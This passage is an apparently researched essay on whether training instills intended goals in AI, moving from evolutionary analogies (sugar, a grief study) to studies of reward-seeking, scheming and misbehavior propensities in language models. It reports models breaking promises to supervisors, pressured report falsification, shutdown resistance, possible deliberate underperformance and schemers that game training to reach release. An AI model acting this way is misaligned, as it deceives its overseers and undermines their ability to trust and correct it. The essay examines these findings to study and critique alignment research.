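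Selection could not correct this in advance, because it acts only on differences that have affected reproduction. A liking for sweetness that would cause trouble in 50,000 years spread just as well as one that wouldn't. A simple liking is also much easier to build into a brain than an understanding of genetics, which no human had until recently.

In *Evolutionary Psychology* (2007), Yudkowsky warned against treating the evolutionary cause of an emotion as a hidden motive. Parental love evolved because it helped our ancestors' children, who carried their genes, to survive. But a parent who comforts a child today acts out of love and isn't secretly thinking about genes.

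### The grief study

His favorite evidence for this separation was a 1989 Canadian study by Charles Crawford and colleagues. He described it in *An Especially Elegant Evpsych Experiment* (2009), relying on Robert Wright's summary in *The Moral Animal*. The researchers asked adults to imagine the deaths of children of different ages and judge which death would cause a parent the greatest sense of loss. Expected grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence and then declined.

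They compared this curve with reproductive value, the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. Reproductive value is lower at birth than in adolescence, because some babies die before they can reproduce, and it falls during adulthood as people use up their fertile years. The grief ratings correlated at 0.64 with reproductive value in Canada and at 0.92 with reproductive value among !Kung foragers.

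If parents tracked their genetic prospects, even unconsciously, the Canadian curve should have fitted their grief better. Yudkowsky concluded that grief follows a pattern set under ancestral conditions and has not adjusted to modern ones. The study is elegant because it compares two evolutionary predictions that are otherwise hard to separate.

This evidence is weaker than the 0.92 correlation suggests. The participants imagined other people's grief, so the study measured beliefs about mourning. Averaging many people's ratings removes most of the disagreement among them and makes a correlation look stronger. Any two curves that rise until adolescence and then fall will also correlate well, whatever produced them. The Canadian and !Kung curves have broadly similar shapes, so the comparison depends on a modest difference at a few ages. The participants may also have thought that a ten-year-old's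 death is sadder because the parents have known the child longer and most of the child's life is still ahead. The result favors an old mechanism over a current calculation of fitness, but it doesn't show that selection shaped the grief curve. Sugar is better evidence, since people plainly eat in ways they wouldn't if they were trying to maximize their fitness.

### From genes to neural networks

Yudkowsky ended his 2007 essay on group selection by recommending evolutionary biology as practice for thinking about "other weird mindish processes", and a commenter guessed that he was preparing his readers for AI. He made the connection explicit in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expanded it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The part of the argument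 that concerns evolution runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive fitness, a simple and exact measure, over a very long time.
2. It produced people who don't pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue things that used to go along with it, such as sweet food and sex.
3. Training a neural network is similar in the relevant way. It strengthens whatever scores well, and developers don't directly choose the motivations that result.
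4. Greater abilities bring new options, and these separate the motivations from the target. People invented contraception, and they invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy.
5. Therefore, training a powerful AI on a target is not enough to make it want that target once its situation changes.

Yudkowsky fears that an AI won't care what its developers want, even if it understands them, just as people who understand natural selection rarely try to have as many descendants as possible. Carlsmith notes that both sides of the philosophical debate about morality expect advanced AI to know what people mean by "goodness".

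In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell rejected the second premise on the grounds that there are now about eight billion humans, which makes the species a great success by evolution's measure. This is a fair reply to the claim that a mismatch must quickly stop the original target from being met. But population size measures what people's behavior has achieved so far, not what they want, and birth rates have fallen sharply in many countries where contraception is easy to get.

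In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala questioned the first premise. He argued that selection favored particular traits in particular places, such as thicker fur in the cold, and that biologists use fitness to summarize how strongly it did so. On this view, humans never had a single target to miss. The objection weakens the claim that evolution optimized hard for one simple goal and failed to instill it. The sugar example still holds, because people like sugar even where liking it no longer has the effect that caused the liking to spread.

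The third premise has attracted the most detailed criticism. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. Evolution shaped people's adult desires only indirectly, through genomes that specify a brain's initial wiring, its learning rules and what it finds rewarding. Each person then acquires most of their values by learning during life. AI training adjusts the network's parameters directly, so Pope compared it to that learning instead.

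This changes the meaning of the ice cream example. Yudkowsky treats ancestral humans as the system in training and modern humans as the same system after release. Pope treats a modern child as a new learner in a new environment. The child's brain rewards eating ice cream, so the child predictably comes to like it. On Pope's reading, the lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding behavior they don't want.

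Pope is right that evolution acted on minds more indirectly than training does, and this makes the human case a poor guide to how large the mismatch will be. But his alternative doesn't support the idea that a learner wants its training signal. People who learn to love ice cream want ice cream, and few would choose a life of direct stimulation to the brain's reward system. Direct adjustment also can't distinguish between two motivations that produce the same behavior throughout training. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a game-playing network trained on levels that always had a coin at the end kept running to the end after the researchers moved the coin.

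Alex Turner, who has worked with Pope, reached a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's without arguing from evolution. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. He imagined a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the robot's thoughts about trash. The robot may later learn how the button works, but it has no reason to seize the button, since nothing in its training strengthened thoughts about pressing buttons. Turner limited the claim to certain common training methods and did not claim that reward-seeking systems are impossible.

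Turner drew a different lesson from the gap. If reward is a tool for shaping a network, developers need a reward that produces good motivations, even if that reward would be unsafe for a superhuman AI to maximize. Those motivations may differ from the reward, just as a parent's praise differs from the kindness it encourages. Turner accepts that training on a target need not create a desire for it, but denies that this alone is bad news. To reach the conclusion in their book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that the motivations an AI does acquire will almost certainly lead it to destroy humanity.

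Reviews of the book challenged the same points. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2025 that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would still pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to produce models that still pursue their intended goals in such environments. Developers can test a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, reward specific behavior and look inside the network. This objection to the third premise is a strong argument against treating humans as a forecast. It is weaker against the fourth premise, because developers can't safely test a model in the situation that worries Yudkowsky most, where it really could take control.

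Later in 2025, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith granted that AI motivations may well be alien but disputed that this would necessarily make an AI unsafe. An AI with strange motivations could still follow instructions safely when it matters, such as when it has a chance to seize power. A person's taste for sucralose is a failure only if the goal is to get calories. Whether an AI's equivalent of sucralose would be dangerous depends on what the AI would do to get it.

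## Inferring a trained model's goals from its training and behavior

Whether an AI with strange motivations is dangerous depends on which motivations it has, and researchers can't yet read these reliably from the network's internal numbers. They can instead try to infer them from the model's training or its behavior.

### Predicting motivations from training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, set out a way to infer a model's motivations from its training. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, any computation inside a model that influences its actions. Turner's trash-collecting robot, for example, might have a pattern that makes it grab any trash in view. A pattern has more influence the more the model's actions would change without it. A motivation is a pattern that predicts which actions will bring about a particular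 result, such as high reward, and favors those actions. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" only to predict behavior, and don't claim that the network contains a separate part corresponding to each motivation.

Their central claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behavior that leads training to strengthen it. To apply this, they draw a graph of causes and effects. A simplified graph for a model that writes code looks like this:

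the model's actions → tests passed, plus a score from a second model → reward → influence on behavior after release → long-term results

A researcher picks a candidate motivation, finds its target on the graph, and works out what a competent model with that motivation would do during training. The arrows then show how far those actions would increase the motivation's own influence after release. A model that wants only to pass correct tests doesn't do as well as it could, because it would earn more reward by also passing faulty tests and pleasing the second model. Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

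- Reward-seekers aim at reward itself. Some close relatives aim at something near it on the graph, such as influence after release.
- Schemers want something further along, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run. They pursue reward in training because they need to reach release to get what they want.
- A mixture of narrow drives might include one for passing tests and another for pleasing the second model, each active only in some situations. With the right weights, the drives add up to the behavior that earns the most reward.

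Models of all three kinds would act alike in training and could act very differently after release. Mallen and Shlegeris consider schemers the most dangerous, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A reward-seeker would probably keep doing whatever it thought a grader would reward, which makes it easier to control. A model with a mixture of drives might or might not behave much as it did in training, depending on the drives.

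If disobeying instructions sometimes earns more reward, training works against the obedience that developers intended. Obedience can still survive, because real training stops well short of producing the behavior that earns the most reward.

A high score in training is therefore no evidence for any one of these candidates over the others. Suppose someone gives reward-seeking a credence of 0.3, scheming 0.1 and narrow drives 0.6, and a high score has a probability of 0.9 under each. Seeing a high score leaves all three credences unchanged. The rival explanations of Yudkowsky's ketchup scene had the same problem, though Mallen and Shlegeris don't draw the comparison.

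Something else has to favor one candidate over another. Mallen and Shlegeris call these considerations implicit priors, and they include:

- **Pretraining.** Models first learn to predict human text, and later training leaves many of the resulting habits alone. Many models probably finish training without cheating in ways that would have paid, because they never tried them.
- **Simplicity.** One general motivation may take up fewer of the network's numbers than a separate drive for every situation, which favors reward-seekers and schemers.
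- **Counting.** A vast number of long-term goals would all lead to scheming, which favors schemers over reward-seekers.
- **Speed.** Narrow drives need little reasoning. Reward-seekers need more, and schemers also have to work out why reward serves their goal.

These considerations conflict, and Mallen and Shlegeris put no numbers on them. One commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing unless we know which goals networks tend to learn. Another argued that if slow reasoning reduces reward, selection already accounts for speed, so speed shouldn't be counted again as a prior. Mallen agreed in part, but replied that a network can do only a limited number of computation steps in one pass, whether or not this affects its reward. The model is therefore more useful for listing possible goals than for choosing among them.

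Mallen and Shlegeris's model also simplifies how companies develop AI. A network that loses reward early on for some form of cheating may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned reward. They concede that their model won't predict motivations well if those depend heavily on the chance order of events in training. Developers also test an AI before release and retrain it if they dislike what they find. For example, they can credibly offer it high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motivation, so testing makes pure reward-seeking less successful. But the same testing could favor skilled schemers, which would decline the offer because they want to be released.

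The commenter Oliver Habryka pointed out that the model leaves out reflection, in which an AI examines and revises its own motivations. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also wished the original had said more about culture. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors, and AIs that share memories and messages may likewise pick up motivations after release that training did not select.

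### A test for reward-seeking

Researchers can tell the candidates apart only in a situation where the candidates predict different behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created one by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team is from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception and similar behavior. They reasoned that a reward-seeker should behave differently when its beliefs about the grader change.

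The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on thousands of invented documents that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved the statement, or recognized a test and acted to please the tester. The documents, which included company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings, described what graders and other authorities prefer. They never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might then have simply copied the behavior.

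The first experiments used coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. If the documents describe a grader that rewards double quotes and the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem early on. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

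They therefore set the grader against another authority and fine-tuned two copies of each model. For one copy, the grader G prefers a feature f and the other authority D prefers its opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the team defines the grader gap:

Grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

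If the first copy uses double quotes 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with D would have a negative gap. If the documents only drew attention to double quotes, both copies would use them more often, and the subtraction would remove most of the effect.

To test the measure on models with known dispositions, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please the grader. On short Python exercises, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean toward graders. They may be right, but someone measuring an unfamiliar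 model wouldn't know to allow for these factors.

Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Mallen and Shlegeris work, supplied two more models, which it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

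Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through a real training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority it read about. Yudkowsky's eye-tracker plan lacked this kind of comparison. The grader gap's growth was clear on short Python exercises and uncertain on some other tasks.

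Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. For one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, the preferences were reversed. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
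|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed the late checkpoint's behavior. The documents didn't teach it to break promises, since it had broken them about as often before the fine-tuning. The researchers found a similar pattern in a scenario that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain these results, because it would have persisted whatever the grader rewarded. Loyalty to the developers can't explain them either, because the copy whose leadership wanted honesty broke its promise 87 percent of the time. Reward-seeking predicts both numbers. A narrow drive to please graders that operates only in tasks like these predicts them too, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some settings but not others.

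The test also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) notes this, though it says that current models probably want the grader's approval mostly for its own sake. It proposes changing a different belief, about whether the grader has any power over the model's long-term goals, because a schemer should lose interest in pleasing a grader that can't help or hinder it.

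The promise-breaking rates come from a single training run, and they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because these checkpoints had no safety training. The fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief. In another experiment, the team tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a test would cause it to lose abilities, to see if it would do badly on purpose. It sometimes scored badly, but its written reasoning showed that it believed it had already lost the abilities and was no longer smart enough to do well. From the scores alone, this would have looked like a strategy to protect itself.

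### Over-reading what models do

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns that research on AI scheming is prone to mistakes of this kind, and compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and her admirers thought she had invented a new phrase. They collected such examples without working out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

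Summerfield and colleagues complained that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and never define what would count as scheming. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to complete a task and also to let itself be shut down, then report resistance when it doesn't always comply. Summerfield and colleagues imagined telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. The model would probably waver then too, and nobody would be alarmed. Without a control like this, researchers can't tell whether the model cares about shutdown or is just inconsistent when its instructions conflict. Like Gould on the bluebirds, they allowed that the hypothesis might be true but objected that it hadn't been properly tested.

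A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need controls. But developers train models never to do certain things, and some experiments test whether that training fully worked. A single failure shows that it didn't, even if the situation was contrived. This is a good defense of those experiments, although such a failure is weak evidence of why the model failed.

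The two sides disagreed more sharply about describing models in terms of beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The researcher replied that the comparison supports such language, because we can describe the beliefs and desires of the character a model plays, and users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant. A commenter added that deceiving people means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so even a definition of deception has to mention beliefs.

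Researchers can test whether talk of belief helps predict behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred from a model's answers a single number for how strongly it believed something, then checked whether that number predicted its responses to new prompts. They found the idea of belief useful for highly capable models. This supports talk of beliefs, but the test didn't cover desires, the other half of the disputed vocabulary.

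*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the stricter objection that no existing experiment on deception establishes that a model is pursuing an objective of its own, because signals from outside the model can already explain the behavior. The o3 results partly answer this. Højmark and colleagues gave the early and late checkpoints the same documents, so the documents alone can't explain why the late one responded so much more to the grader's preferences. The most likely cause is the training between the two. But someone could still say that an objective instilled by training comes from outside the model, and the dispute is then partly about what "its own" means.

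### Which circumstances change a model's behavior?

The UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues work, has since published a study with many more controls. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each one, the model had an opportunity for what the researchers call unsanctioned behavior, such as failing to send an email its user asked for. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples.

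Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether the model faced replacement, and whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or to avoid misaligned behavior.

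Järviniemi and colleagues studied how much each factor changed the rate of misbehavior, because the rate alone has too many possible explanations. A model that interferes with its own shutdown might be trying to preserve itself, or the researchers might have built a scenario that could make it do almost anything. If self-preservation is the cause, removing the threat should change the rate. They measured proportional changes in odds, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts about as much as one from 33 to 50 percent.

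Even this comparison can mislead if researchers design the scenario carelessly. Misbehavior was so rare that the first versions of the tests typically produced none, so the team had to rewrite them. Suppose researchers start with a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and rewrite it until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and misbehavior becomes rarer. The drop may not be evidence of self-preservation, because they chose every other detail for how well it worked in combination with the threat, and almost any change might have reduced the misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To guard against it, they tested their rewrites on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the factors, and looked for changes that raised the average rate of misbehavior across combinations.

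Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behavior. The strategic share was between 30 and 70 percent for most of the 17 models with enough data and showed no clear trend as models became more capable. It's hard to say whether half is a lot, because the figure depends on which 12 factors the researchers picked and how they divided them into strategic and non-strategic, which they describe as a judgment call.

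The individual factors are more informative. In 92 percent of the cases where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehavior. More capable models also tended to react more strongly to conflicts, which could be worrying. The effect was especially large for recent Claude models in the unsent-email scenario. But the researchers read the transcripts and found that these models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. That counted as unsanctioned behavior, though a cautious assistant might well do the same.

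Whether the action would work made little difference to the models' behavior. This is some evidence against the models pursuing a result, because if they were, their behavior should depend on whether the action would achieve it. The evidence is limited, because the clues about whether the action would work were often subtler than those about threats and conflicts, and the models may have missed them. The models also sometimes recognized that they were in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they would need an explicit account of what a model believes about its situation and what it is trying to achieve before they could say whether its misbehavior was strategic.
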